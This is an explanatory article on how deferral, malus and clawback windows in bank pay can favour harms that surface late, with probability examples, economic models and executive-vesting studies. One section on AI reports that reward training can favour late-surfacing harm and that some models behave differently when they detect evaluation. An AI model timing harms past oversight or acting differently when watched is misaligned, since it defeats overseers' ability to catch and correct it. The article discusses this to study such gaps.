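# Harms that surface after deferral and clawback periods end

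## How deferred pay, malus and clawback work

Deferral and clawback keep part of an employee's pay at risk for some years after the work that earned it. They matter most in banking, where a loan or trade can look profitable in the year of the bonus and lose money much later. Under deferral, the employer holds back part of an award and pays it out over the following years. Clawback lets the employer demand the return of money it has already paid. Both powers lapse after a time, and the employee loses no pay for harm discovered after that. A similar gap can arise wherever people judge conduct by its results but stop checking at some point, as they do when they train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

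### One bonus, year by year

*Bonus regulation* (Angeli and Gitay, 2015), an article in the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin*, gives the example of a banker awarded a £500,000 bonus at the end of a year, half in cash and half in the bank's shares. UK rules at the time let the bank pay no more than 40% of such an award immediately, so the banker receives £200,000 at once, in Year 0, and £100,000 in each of Years 1, 2 and 3.

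Holding back the £300,000 is deferral. Each part *vests*, or becomes the banker's own, when its year comes round. Until then the bank can reduce or cancel it, which is called *malus*. Suppose that in Year 2, before that year's payment, the bank discovers misconduct by the banker and applies malus in full. It cancels the payments for Years 2 and 3, which total £200,000. The banker still has £300,000, made up of the original £200,000 and the £100,000 from Year 1. That money has vested, so to get it back the bank needs *clawback*, which makes a current or former employee repay an award already received. UK regulators first required banks to have this power over awards made from January 2015. Under the rules that Angeli and Gitay describe, it lasted for seven years from the date of the award, or up to ten for senior managers if an enquiry was still open.

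What the bank can do therefore depends on when it finds out:

| When the misconduct comes to light | Malus can cancel | Only clawback can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Year 1 payment | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Before the Year 2 payment | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Before the Year 3 payment | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| After the Year 3 payment, up to Year 7 | nothing | £500,000 |
| After Year 7, with no enquiry open | nothing | nothing |

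Clawback also has narrower legal grounds than malus. A bank could apply malus for misconduct, a failure of risk management, or a severe decline in the firm's performance. The minimum grounds for clawback did not include a decline in performance, because the regulator thought individuals should have to repay only if they bore some responsibility for what went wrong. So a banker who took a risk in good faith could keep all £500,000 even if it badly damaged the bank's results in Year 4.

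The figures in the example are now out of date. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, changed the rules in its policy statement *PS21/25* (2025). Deferral now lasts at least four years but covers only 40% of the first £660,000. The banker would receive £300,000 of the same award immediately and £200,000 later. If the deferred money were paid in four equal parts, full malus in Year 2 would save the bank £150,000, compared with £200,000 under the older rules, so a longer deferral period can leave less money at stake.

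A bank can also cut awards other than the one that the misconduct helped to earn. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018) lists a third tool beside malus and clawback, in-year adjustment, which cuts the bonus an employee was about to receive for the current year. The Prudential Regulation Authority lets firms reduce unvested pay from other years for an old offence, and expects them to freeze vesting during an investigation. A banker who stays and keeps earning bonuses can therefore lose pay over old misconduct for longer than the table suggests. Malus can't be applied to a banker who left long ago and whose last award has vested.

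### Windows, latency and tail risk

Whether these measures take effect depends on two lengths of time. The *window* is the period during which someone can still reduce the reward or hold the responsible person to account. *Latency* is the time between an act and the moment its harm becomes visible. If both are measured from the act, the harm becomes visible too late when its latency exceeds the window. In practice, a bank's periods run from the award, which comes at the end of the working year, so a bad decision made in January stays exposed for most of a year longer than one made in December.

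Harm in banking can take years to surface. Angeli and Gitay point to payment protection insurance, which British banks mis-sold for years before the practice came to light. They also cite Libor, the benchmark for interest rates between banks, which traders were manipulating before the financial crisis of 2007–08. The fines came several years after the crisis. The case for deferral starts from such delays. In its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), an international response to the crisis, the Financial Stability Forum asked firms to match the timing of payouts to the time over which risks play out. This is difficult because that time varies so much between jobs. As the Forum noted, a currency trader who holds no positions overnight runs risks that begin and end within the day, while the value of an exotic product may rest on assumptions whose failure nobody sees for years.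 A single deferral period for everyone will therefore be too long for some jobs and too short for others.

Some harms have no fixed delay before they surface. *Tail risk* is a small chance of a very large loss, which leaves results looking good until the loss occurs. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, a speech given as head of research at the International Monetary Fund, used the example of an investment manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. Most of the time, the manager collects the premiums and appears to beat competitors without taking more risk than they do. Occasionally the borrower defaults, and investors learn too late what risk they were exposed to. That risk exists from the first day, but the loss might come next month or in twenty years. Deferred pay can be reduced in response only if the loss occurs before the deferral period ends, which is unlikely for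 periods of the usual length.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists treat this as a *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, hires an agent, such as a manager, to act on its behalf, but their interests differ and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. In Angeli and Gitay's account, a manager who takes bigger risks than the shareholders want collects a large bonus straight away and is not liable for later losses. Rajan described the same imbalance among fund managers, whose pay rose sharply after good results and fell only slightly after bad ones. This was partly because pay grew with the size of the fund, and investors were quick to join successful funds but slow to leave poor ones. As a remedy, Rajan suggested an early form of deferral in which managers would put, say, 10% of their pay into the assets they managed and leave it there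 until a year after they quit.

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses how long to defer pay when the consequences of an action emerge only gradually. Each further year of waiting brings more evidence about what the agent did. But agents are impatient and need money to live on in the meantime, so delay makes the same incentive more expensive to provide. The best payment date balances the extra evidence against the extra expense. A window that closes before all the harm has emerged may therefore be a reasonable compromise, and does not show that anyone set out to escape blame.

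Shareholders may themselves want more risk than is good for everyone else, in which case a bonus that ties bankers closely to shareholders does little for the public. Angeli and Gitay call this a secondary agency problem, but it is the main one in Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In that paper's model, shareholders who expect the state to rescue a failing bank can borrow cheaply for risky projects, so they write contracts that reward bankers for taking risks. The model also implies that early payout dates are not reliable evidence that a contract gives strong incentives to take risks.

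### Three routes to late harm

A bank's sales team might sell an unsuitable product whose damage surfaces in the eighth year, after every power to recover the bonuses has lapsed. At least three different sequences of events could have led to this situation.

The team may have known when the window closed and picked this product because complaints would arrive later, which is *deliberate timing*. Another possibility is *selection*, in which nobody considered the dates, but the bank kept and promoted the people with the best figures. Sellers whose products failed quickly lost their bonuses or their jobs, while those whose products failed slowly rose and trained others. After some years the bank was full of slow-failing products, and the window had shaped behaviour without anyone intending it. A third possibility is *plain delay*, in which the team would have sold the same product under any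 pay scheme and the harm took eight years to show.

A longer window has a different effect in each case. It can deter people who would deliberately time harm to surface after the window closes. Where the cause is selection, it changes who gets ahead. Where harm is simply slow to surface, it makes more people pay for the harm they did, which may be fair but doesn't prevent any of that harm.

A harm that surfaces late does not show whether the person responsible was *gaming* the pay scheme, meaning knowingly exploiting it. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) imagine a trader who earns bonuses by selling options that ruin the fund if the market falls sharply. The trader may be gaming the scheme, may sincerely but wrongly believe in a gift for spotting bargains, or may actually have the gift. All three produce the same record for years, and even after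 a crash the cheat can say that the bet was sensible and the outcome unlucky. A deluded trader who prospers is a case of selection, not gaming. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* gives a related theoretical result, that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on their past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawback do not solve this problem unless someone can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Figures on how long harms take to surface do not reveal motive either. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that 70% of adverse outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but a sizeable share would surface later even if bankers knew nothing about deferral.

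Better evidence comes from comparing people who face different windows, or the same people before and after a window changes:

- Deliberate timing predicts that individuals respond to their own dates. Risky decisions should cluster where their harm will fall just after vesting, and staff already in post should change their conduct soon after a regulator lengthens the period. Messages that discuss the dates would be stronger evidence still.
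- Selection predicts little change in how any one person behaves. What should change is who wins promotion, who stays and who receives more money to manage, so the effect should build up over years as staff turn over.
- Plain delay predicts the same rate of harm among comparable people with a different window, or with no bonus at all.

Even this comparison can mislead, because shareholders can respond to a longer deferral period by raising salaries or changing the size of bonuses. A change in risk-taking may then reflect the new pay package more than the longer deferral. The routes can also combine, as when a firm promotes people who deliberately time harm to surface after the deferral and clawback periods end.

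### The counterparts in AI

AI developers also use rewards, but these are scores rather than pay. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, a procedure gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This doesn't require the model to want the reward.

For qualities that are hard to specify, such as helpfulness, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model (a system that generates text) that can already follow users' questions. They collect people's preferences between possible answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Then they train the language model to give answers that the reward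 model scores highly. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the comparisons are usually represented by the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The formula does not include what happens after the person chooses.

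When a model is trained on ratings, harms that appear after a rating is given don't count toward it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave before learning how their purchases had turned out. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the advice to the customers fell. They proposed *hindsight feedback* instead, in which the evaluator gives a rating after seeing real or simulated consequences. This is similar to deferring pay until results are known. Clawback has no close equivalent, because once a rating has changed the model, developers have to undo its effect with more training.

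A model's harms can also surface after three other periods end. The first is testing before release, which will miss harms that take longer to appear than the tests allow. The second is the model's time in service, when its developer can still correct or withdraw it. This period ends when the model is retired, even if people still rely on its code or advice. The third is the limited time the law gives injured people to claim. Some legal systems add a *long-stop period*, after which a claim fails even if nobody could have discovered the harm sooner.

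Training can favour actions whose harm appears late without any scheming by the model, because it strengthens whatever scored well. Deliberate timing requires much more, because a model would have to recognise when scrutiny ends and choose an action because its harm will come afterwards. Some models have part of that ability. They can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an announcement of an international scientific review. Behaving better under observation still falls short of preferring slow harm to fast harm. AI researchers have an advantage over people who study banks on this question, because they can train the same model twice, changing only when the feedback arrives, and compare the results.

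## Why a fixed window favours slow-surfacing harm

Suppose a banker can profit at the bank's expense in two ways that do equal damage. The damage from one usually surfaces within a couple of years, while the damage from the other usually takes most of a decade to surface. If the bank can cancel the banker's bonus only during the first three years, the banker risks far less by choosing the slow harm. Some simple probability shows how much less, and why lengthening a short window can make slow harm relatively more attractive.

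### Two harms and one deferred bonus

Assume that a harm is equally likely to surface in any month until it does surface, and that this takes m years on average. The number m is the harm's *mean latency*. The probability that the harm surfaces within a window of W years is then

1 − e^(−W/m)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the window is as long as the mean latency, the probability is about 63%, so more than a third of such harms still surface too late.

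Now give the fast harm a mean latency of 2 years and the slow harm one of 8 years. The banker has £300,000 of deferred pay, which all vests on the day the window closes unless the harm has surfaced by then. The banker's expected loss is £300,000 multiplied by the probability above:

| Window | Expected loss from the fast harm | Expected loss from the slow harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £118,000 | £35,000 | £83,000 |
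| 3 years | £233,000 | £94,000 | £139,000 |
| 7 years | £291,000 | £175,000 | £116,000 |
| 10 years | £298,000 | £214,000 | £84,000 |

The difference equals £300,000 × (e^(−W/8) − e^(−W/2)). It peaks at about £142,000, when the window W is roughly 3.7 years. Before that point, an extra month is more likely to expose the fast harm than the slow one. Afterwards, most fast harm has already surfaced, so extra time mainly exposes slow harm.

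A longer window makes both harms less attractive compared with honest work, but a window of three or four years gives the banker the strongest reason to pick the slow harm over the fast one. Suppose the fast harm would bring the banker £250,000 in other ways, such as through a promotion, and the slow harm £150,000. With a one-year window, the fast harm is worth £132,000 after the expected loss and the slow harm £115,000, so the banker picks the fast one. With a three-year window, the fast harm is worth £17,000 and the slow harm £56,000, so the banker switches to the slow one. With a seven-year window, neither is worth doing.

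If a regulator lengthened this banker's window from one year to three, the fast harm would soon disappear. The slow harm that replaced it would take years to show up, so the reform would at first look better than it was. With a seven-year window, the same banker would behave honestly.

That is deliberate timing, but selection can also favour slow harm without anyone planning it. Suppose a bank has 300 salespeople. A hundred sell sound products, a hundred sell products that fail fast and a hundred sell products that fail slowly, with the same latencies as before. The bank dismisses anyone whose product fails within three years. It then still employs all 100 sellers of sound products, about 69 sellers of slow-failing ones and 22 sellers of fast-failing ones. The slow group has grown from 33% of the sales force to 36%, although nobody changed what they sold. With a seven-year window, about 42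 of the slow group and 3 of the fast group would remain, and the slow group's share would fall to 29%. A long window therefore helps against selection too, but nearly all the remaining sellers of bad products would be selling slow-failing ones.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The calculation treats £1 in ten years as worth £1 today. A banker who discounts future money at a continuous rate of 10% a year would care less about losing a distant payment. In today's money, the difference between the two harms would then peak at about 2.6 years instead of 3.7, and a longer window would no longer always deter the slow harm more. The banker's expected loss from the slow harm, also in today's money, would rise to about £87,000 at six and a half years, then fall to £79,000 at ten years and £57,000 at fifteen. It would fall because the banker values such a distant bonus much less, even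 though the chance of exposure by then is high. The bank could restore the deterrent only by deferring a larger sum.

The difference also depends on the single vesting date. If the bank instead paid £100,000 in each of Years 1, 2 and 3, the banker's expected losses would be about £180,000 for the fast harm and £65,000 for the slow one. The difference would shrink from £139,000 to £115,000, but only because the bank would make the first payments before either harm had much time to surface. The banker would expect to lose less from either harm than under a single payment at Year 3.

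The problem is worse if harms surface at a fixed time rather than at a constant rate. If the fast harm always surfaced after exactly two years and the slow one after exactly eight, any window longer than two years and shorter than eight would cost the banker the whole £300,000 for the fast harm and nothing for the slow one. Some harms do surface at a fairly predictable time. A mortgage with a low introductory rate is more likely to go wrong when the rate rises, and the lender knows from the start when that will be. Deliberate timing is much easier with such harms than with those nobody can predict.

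The model also leaves out every punishment except the lost bonus. Dismissal, a damaged reputation and prosecution may still be possible after the window closes, and they reduce the advantage of slow harm. In the model, the bank also always recognises the harm and traces it to the right person. In practice this presumably gets harder as years pass, which would increase the advantage of slow harm.

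Finally, a large enough reward can outweigh the threat of losing it. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) note that a bank can still encourage risky projects under clawback if it pays nothing for mediocre results and a great deal for strong ones. Suppose a safe strategy earns a chief executive £100,000, while a risky one with the slow harm's latency earns £500,000 that the bank can reclaim. With a three-year window, the risky strategy is still worth about £344,000 on average. The window would have to last almost 13 years for the two strategies to be worth the same.

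### Hidden tail risk

Fund managers can sell insurance against rare disasters instead of searching for a product that fails slowly. In an example from Rajan's speech, a manager guarantees other firms' debts. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening each year takes about nine and a half years to happen on average, and there is a 35% chance that none will happen in ten years.

Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, explains why managers would choose this kind of risk over others. Investors see results only at regular intervals and compare a manager with competitors who follow a similar strategy. If the manager simply made bigger bets, investors would notice the larger swings in returns. Selling disaster insurance causes hardly any visible fluctuation, so the manager looks excellent on the usual measure of skill, *alpha*, the return beyond what a fund's risk would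 justify. Rajan argued that estimating true performance takes far longer than the period over which a typical manager's rewards depend on it.

A long record can understate risk, as it did for hedge funds that traded on small price differences between bonds. Between 1990 and 1997, according to Rajan, their worst average monthly loss was 2.58%. In September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, they lost 6.45%, and in October another 6.09%. An investor relying on the earlier eight years of results would have expected the worst month to be less than half as bad. A deferral period that ended in 1997 would have expired before the losses, whether it had lasted three years or seven.

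Something similar happened to American money market funds, which investors treat as almost as safe as cash. Some had used risky derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices, to raise their returns. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 1994, several came close to being worth less than the money investors had put in, and parent companies had to rescue some of them.

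These cases fit Rajan's account, but they don't show whether the managers knew the risks they were taking. Some may have believed that their positions would offset one another, as they had in calmer markets, and learned only in the crisis that they could all fall together. Bad incentives alone don't easily explain the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, because its managers had invested heavily in the fund themselves and stood to lose from a delayed disaster.

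Selection does not depend on such knowledge, because investors who chase high returns send their money to sellers of disaster insurance as long as no disaster happens. Rajan thought the temptation to sell such insurance was greatest in young, small funds, which gain most from new investors and have few future fees to lose if they fail. Established managers are tempted instead to copy one another, because investors forgive losses that everyone shares. When many managers follow the same trade, they can push prices far from their underlying value and make a sudden, large correction more likely, which adds to the risk that individual managers are hiding.

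Rajan doubted that disclosure would solve this. A supervisor who wanted to know a trading firm's exposure would need all of its positions and its plans for changing them, and the information would soon be out of date. He had more hope for his proposal to keep some of managers' pay in the fund, ideally for a significant part of an asset price cycle. He also noted an obvious way around it, which is for a manager to quietly make private trades that cancel out the exposure.

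### Copying a skilled manager's record

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) uses the story of a man called Oz to show how well someone with no skill can imitate someone who has it. Oz raises $100 million and promises investors at least ten percentage points a year more than government bonds pay.

Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells about 111 options, each paying $1 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A fair price for each is $100,000, so the sale brings in about $11 million. The fund now holds $111 million, enough to pay every buyer in full, and Oz puts it all into one-year government bonds at 4%.

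Each year there is a 90% chance that the event does not happen, in which case the fund keeps everything and ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise it pays out $111 million, and investors are left with $4.5 million. The average return is about 4%, which investors could have had by buying the bonds themselves. But Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%, which are common hedge fund fees, so he can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that the event does not happen in those five years and nobody finds out what Oz did.

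The trick works for almost any record a skilled manager could produce. Suppose the skilled manager's fund grows to x times what the ordinary investment would be worth. To copy this, an unskilled manager sells options that will ruin the fund with probability 1 − 1/x. At a fair price, the proceeds let the manager hold x dollars' worth of the ordinary investment for every dollar investors contributed. With probability 1/x, the options expire unused and the fund matches the skilled manager's; otherwise it is left with nothing. Since x × 1/x = 1, the copy adds no value on average.

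Modest success is therefore easy to fake for a long time. A manager who beats the market by 2% a year for five years ends up with about 1.10 times what the market would have produced, and an impostor has a 91% chance of copying that. The chance is still 82% for ten years of the same performance. An impostor who aims to double investors' money relative to the market succeeds half the time, whether the doubling takes three years or thirty. Extra years help investors only to the extent that the impostor has to keep claiming extra returns.

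Deferring Oz's fees would therefore take away less than one might expect. Suppose investors held all his fees until the end of Year 5 and cancelled them if the fund had crashed. Oz would have a 59% chance of collecting about $27 million, so his expected earnings would still be about $16 million. Extending the window beyond Year 5 wouldn't help, because the last options would have expired and there would be no hidden loss left to discover. Unlike the banker with the slow product, whose harm was certain to surface eventually, Oz could expose investors to serious danger, get lucky, and leave no damage as evidence.

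Oz's odds help to explain why Foster and Young found, in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, that deferral and clawback are inadequate when investors cannot see managers' positions. An alternative abstract of the paper adds that even if investors imposed outright penalties for bad results, unskilled managers could still capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled ones. Anyone who could inspect Oz's fund would see the options, and therefore the risk, on the first day, although the loss would come only with the event.

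Access may not be enough, however. *The Hedge Fund Game* uses a deliberately simple scheme and suggests that more complicated versions would be hard to spot even in a detailed audit. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007) recommends that funds register and report their returns from the start, tell investors how much they could lose, or guarantee that losses would stay below some limit. The guarantee would apply from the first day without anyone having to guess the manager's motives.

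The theorem applies most directly to outside investors who see only returns. A bank can check its traders' positions daily, so it has a chance to cut a bonus for excessive risk before any loss occurs. How much this helps depends on whether its risk managers understand the positions and whether its shareholders want them to object. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp consider the possibility that shareholders don't want this.

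### When a longer deferral period backfires

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that requiring longer windows is an unreliable way for regulators to correct any bias towards slow harm, because shareholders who wanted a risky bank before the rule still want one afterwards and can adjust the rest of the pay package accordingly.

In the model, a bank manager decides once how much effort to put into managing risk. This effort makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date, but nobody else sees it, so shareholders can learn about it only by watching whether the bank survives. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful manager's bank would last 40 years on average and a careless manager's 20, each with a constant yearly risk of failure. The chance of surviving one year is about 98% under the careful manager and 95% under the careless one, so a year's survival is almost worthless as evidence of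 care. Over ten years the chances are 78% and 61%, which makes survival better evidence but still far from conclusive.

Let Δr be the amount by which the impatient manager's yearly discount rate exceeds the shareholders'. For a bonus due in t years to be worth £1 to the manager today, shareholders have to set aside e^(Δr × t) pounds. If Δr is 10%, that comes to £1.35 for a three-year delay and £2.72 for ten years.

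The model brings the evidence and the expense together in one condition. Write I(t) for the *informativeness* of survival up to date t, meaning the proportional increase in the chance of surviving that long when the manager tries slightly harder. A bonus that is worth B to the manager today will motivate the desired effort if

B × I(t) = the manager's personal cost of trying slightly harder

Later payment makes I(t) larger, so a smaller B is enough. Shareholders gain from waiting as long as I(t) grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of delay. If the bank's yearly risk of failure is constant, I(t) is proportional to t and its growth rate is 1/t. The best payment date is then 1/Δr, or ten years for a Δr of 10% and four years for a Δr of 25%. This assumes that the manager has no better offer elsewhere.

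A regulator makes the contract more expensive by setting a minimum period longer than shareholders would have chosen. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the extra expense as a tax. The effect on the bank's safety depends on whether the tax falls more heavily on contracts that call for careless management or on those that call for careful management.

The answer is clearest when managers have good alternatives, such as jobs at hedge funds that the rules don't cover. The bank must then match the value of those offers whatever contract it writes, and the cheapest way to get more effort from a pay package of a given value is to pay it later and make it depend on longer survival. Contracts for careful managers therefore already have late payment dates, and a moderate minimum period doesn't affect them. It raises the cost only of contracts for less careful management, so shareholders ask for more care.

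When managers lack good alternatives, shareholders can also get more effort by offering a bigger bonus, and moderate deferral may help or hurt, depending on how the evidence arrives. In one family of examples, a slightly longer deferral period reduces effort if each extra year brings less new evidence than the one before, has no effect if every year brings the same amount, and increases effort if later years bring more. The last case resembles slow-surfacing harm, where the early years reveal little, so the model gives some support to deferral in the cases that worry regulators most. But a regulator would have to know that later years bring more evidence in the particular job.

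Very long minimum deferral periods have the wrong effect in every version of the model. More effort requires a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to delay. As the minimum period grows, this expense eventually outweighs everything else, and shareholders ask for less and less effort. The model doesn't show how long the period must be before the harm begins. Hoffmann and colleagues describe most real interventions as small, often about a year beyond what firms would have chosen, so this result may not apply to current rules.

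In this model, clawback means cancelling unpaid bonuses if the bank fails, and it adds nothing to deferral. Shareholders who must wait four years before paying a bonus will already make it conditional on the bank surviving that long, since the wait gives them the extra evidence anyway. If the manager has good alternatives and the required period is long, shareholders will also replace part of the bonus with salary, which the rule does not cover. Extending clawback to salaries would prevent this substitution and could make a long period effective, although the regulator would still need detailed knowledge to set its length.

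For this reason, the authors' summary of the paper first recommends making shareholders contribute more of the bank's money, so that they lose more if it fails. Shareholders would then have reason to hire and reward careful managers, and they know more than a regulator about how long each job's risks take to appear. The summary recommends pay rules as a supplement for when regulators can't raise capital requirements far enough.

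An earlier model by the same economists, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014), fits ordinary sales staff better. In it, an employee has to find customers and also check that the deals are sound. Without regulation, a bank may pay part of the bonus for signing a customer, whatever happens later. A mandatory delay leads the bank to make that part depend on how the deal turns out, so the employee has more reason to be careful. This helps most when the bank relies on strong rewards for finding business. If those rewards are weak, or someone else does the checking, the rule mainly makes careful work more expensive to reward, and the employee may become less careful.

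Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden, discussing a 2019 draft of the later paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, praised its view of pay rules as one part of financial regulation but questioned how much it could predict. He thought that models of this kind yield almost no predictions without strong assumptions. The results also depend on how impatient the manager is, which only the manager may know. His most serious complaint was that the manager in the model chooses how hard to work but not how much risk to take, although regulators were worried about risk-taking. He ended by asking whether the real message was that regulators should leave incentive pay alone.

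The published version partly answers the complaint about risk with an example in which a manager chooses both average profit and its variability. In the example, shareholders would reward a riskier, less profitable plan after one year and a safer, more profitable one after three, so a three-year minimum would make only the riskier plan more expensive. The example is not a full model, and its conclusion depends on the assumed payment dates.

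The main model also leaves out part of the problem of slow harm. Its manager can make failure less likely at every date but can't trade an early failure for a late one, which is what the banker in the two-latency example does. That example suggests that a window of medium length may move harm past the deadline, while Hoffmann and colleagues show that a very long one may lead shareholders to stop paying for care. Neither analysis gives regulators a number of years that is safe for every job.

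### The last years before a departure

A manager's departure can shorten the window even when the rules stay the same. Rajan's proposal would release a manager's stake one year after departure. Harm from an action taken three years before leaving would therefore have four years to surface while the stake is still withheld, but harm from an action taken in the final week would have only one.

With the latencies used earlier, the chance of harm surfacing in time falls between those two dates from 86% to 39% for the fast harm and from 39% to 12% for the slow one. A manager about to leave therefore has little to fear from the fast harm and almost nothing to fear from the slow one. Holding the stake for a fixed number of years after each decision, instead of after the departure, would remove this effect, but a departing manager would still have no future bonuses or promotions at that firm to lose.

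Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas study the same problem for chief executives in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* (2019). In their model, a chief executive can improve current results in ways that reduce the firm's later value. The firm knows this, designs the best contract it can, and defers part of the pay. Pay still vests at an increasing rate as the executive's time in office runs out, and manipulation gets worse in the final years. The firm accepts some manipulation because a contract that removed all temptation would also give the executive too little reason to work.

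## What executives do when their shares are about to vest

A chief executive cuts the research budget in spring and sells a large block of shares the same month. Two years later the company has few new products and its share price has fallen. These events alone don't show whether the executive sacrificed the company's future to sell at a good price, or knew before investors did that its prospects were already poor and the research was no longer worth paying for.

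Economists call this an *identification problem* because the data are consistent with several causes, and researchers can't tell which one is responsible. Studying pay contracts alone doesn't solve it, since boards write them with the company's prospects in mind. A board that expects few worthwhile projects might choose short vesting periods, and the company would then have both short vesting and low investment without one causing the other.

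### Dates fixed years in advance

Large American companies pay their chief executives partly in shares and partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of John Eyler of Toys "R" Us, who received 20,000 shares on 1 April 2004. Half were due to vest on 1 April 2006 and the rest a year later. Nobody setting those dates in 2004 could have known how the toy trade would be doing in the spring of 2006, so if Eyler's conduct had changed as the 2006 date approached, the date would be a better explanation than the state of the business.

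This only works if executives sell when their shares vest, and many do. Chief executives sold some equity in 57% of the months in which their shares vested, and in 32% of the months in which their options vested. Executives have most of their wealth in one company and want to spread it, and they owe tax on shares that vest. Many companies also require them to keep a minimum holding. Only vested shares count towards it, so newly vested shares free older ones for sale.

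Vesting therefore ends a period in which executives are disciplined mainly by the share price rather than by malus. An executive gets less for the shares if harm surfaces before the sale, but whoever holds them later bears the loss if it surfaces afterwards. Comparing quarters with a lot of vesting to quarters with little, at the same company and under the same executive, is useful because selection can't easily explain a difference between them.

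### Investment in vesting quarters

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) made this comparison in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, using pay data for 2006 to 2010 that covered 26,724 quarters of chief executives' time in office. For each quarter, they added up the value of the shares and options due to vest, counting each option as a fraction of a share according to how closely its value follows the share price. Nothing vested in 62% of the quarters. The average was $785,000 over all quarters, or about $2.1 million over the quarters when something vested.

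They then looked at how spending on research, buildings and equipment changed from the quarter before. They adjusted for each company's usual pattern, the season, its cash and debt, its recent share returns and the executive's other pay. When vesting equity was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, annual investment growth was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. The executive's share sales in the same quarter were $140,000 higher, an increase equal to 16% of average sales.

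When Edmans and colleagues used actual share sales instead of vesting dates, they found almost no link with investment, probably because many sales are unplanned. An executive who suddenly needs cash sells shares without having had time to cut investment first.

The link between vesting and spending cuts held among grants at least two years old, which makes it less likely that boards foresaw a lean quarter and arranged for shares to vest then. It also held among shares that vest only with time, so it can't be explained alone by spending cuts that help a company hit a profit target and so trigger vesting.

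The possibility that the cuts were good for the company is harder to rule out. Chief executives may like to spend too much, and wanting a high share price might make them drop wasteful projects. If so, they would probably have made savings elsewhere too, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in running costs or the cost of goods relative to sales. They also found some evidence that investment recovered over the next three quarters, which would be odd if the projects had been wasteful. This recovery makes the cuts look short-sighted, but it also makes the harm look smaller, because starting a project a few months late does much less damage than never starting it.

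The cuts were concentrated at companies with few institutional investors, who have more reason than small shareholders to study long-run value. By one measure, the link between vesting and cuts was about six times as strong at these companies as at those where institutions held more. It also tended to be stronger among older chief executives, who have less of their careers left to protect.

The study's best evidence of intent comes from earnings forecasts. A company with one standard deviation more vesting equity was 4 percentage points more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a cent a share or less, compared with a usual rate of 11.1%. It was no more likely to beat them by a wider margin. Analysts had also raised their forecasts during the quarter, and companies had issued more positive guidance. An executive who wants to sell at a high price would do this, releasing nearly all the good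 news before the sale but keeping back enough to avoid a disappointment afterwards.

### An accounting rule that removed vesting periods

A sudden change in vesting periods is a better test than ordinary variation, and American companies went through one in 2005 and 2006. In December 2004 the US accounting standards body adopted FAS 123-R, a rule that made companies count stock options as an expense, including old options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the expense for those old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that did so. Chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78% at these companies.

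These companies chose to accelerate vesting, so comparing them with companies that didn't would bring back the identification problem. Fast-growing companies, for instance, tend to use a lot of options and also to invest heavily. Ladika and Sautner instead used differences in when companies' financial years ended. The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies with years ending in June had to comply from July 2005, and those with years ending in December from January 2006, so both had to accelerate vesting during 2005 to avoid the charge. Companies with years ending in March had until the end of March 2006. Most companies had picked their year-ends long before anyone proposed the rule, and those with earlier and later deadlines were otherwise much alike.

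Removing the vesting periods led chief executives to cut research and capital spending by a combined $14 million at the median company. Executives whose horizons had shortened more made larger cuts. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the following year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got.

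The timing argument holds up fairly well. In an earlier draft of the paper, Ladika and Sautner (2014) ran the same comparison on the years before the rule and found no difference in investment, so companies with late year-ends had not been cutting back all along. The draft also found cuts only in industries with little competition. In a more competitive industry, a company that cuts investment may suffer too soon for the executive to profit.

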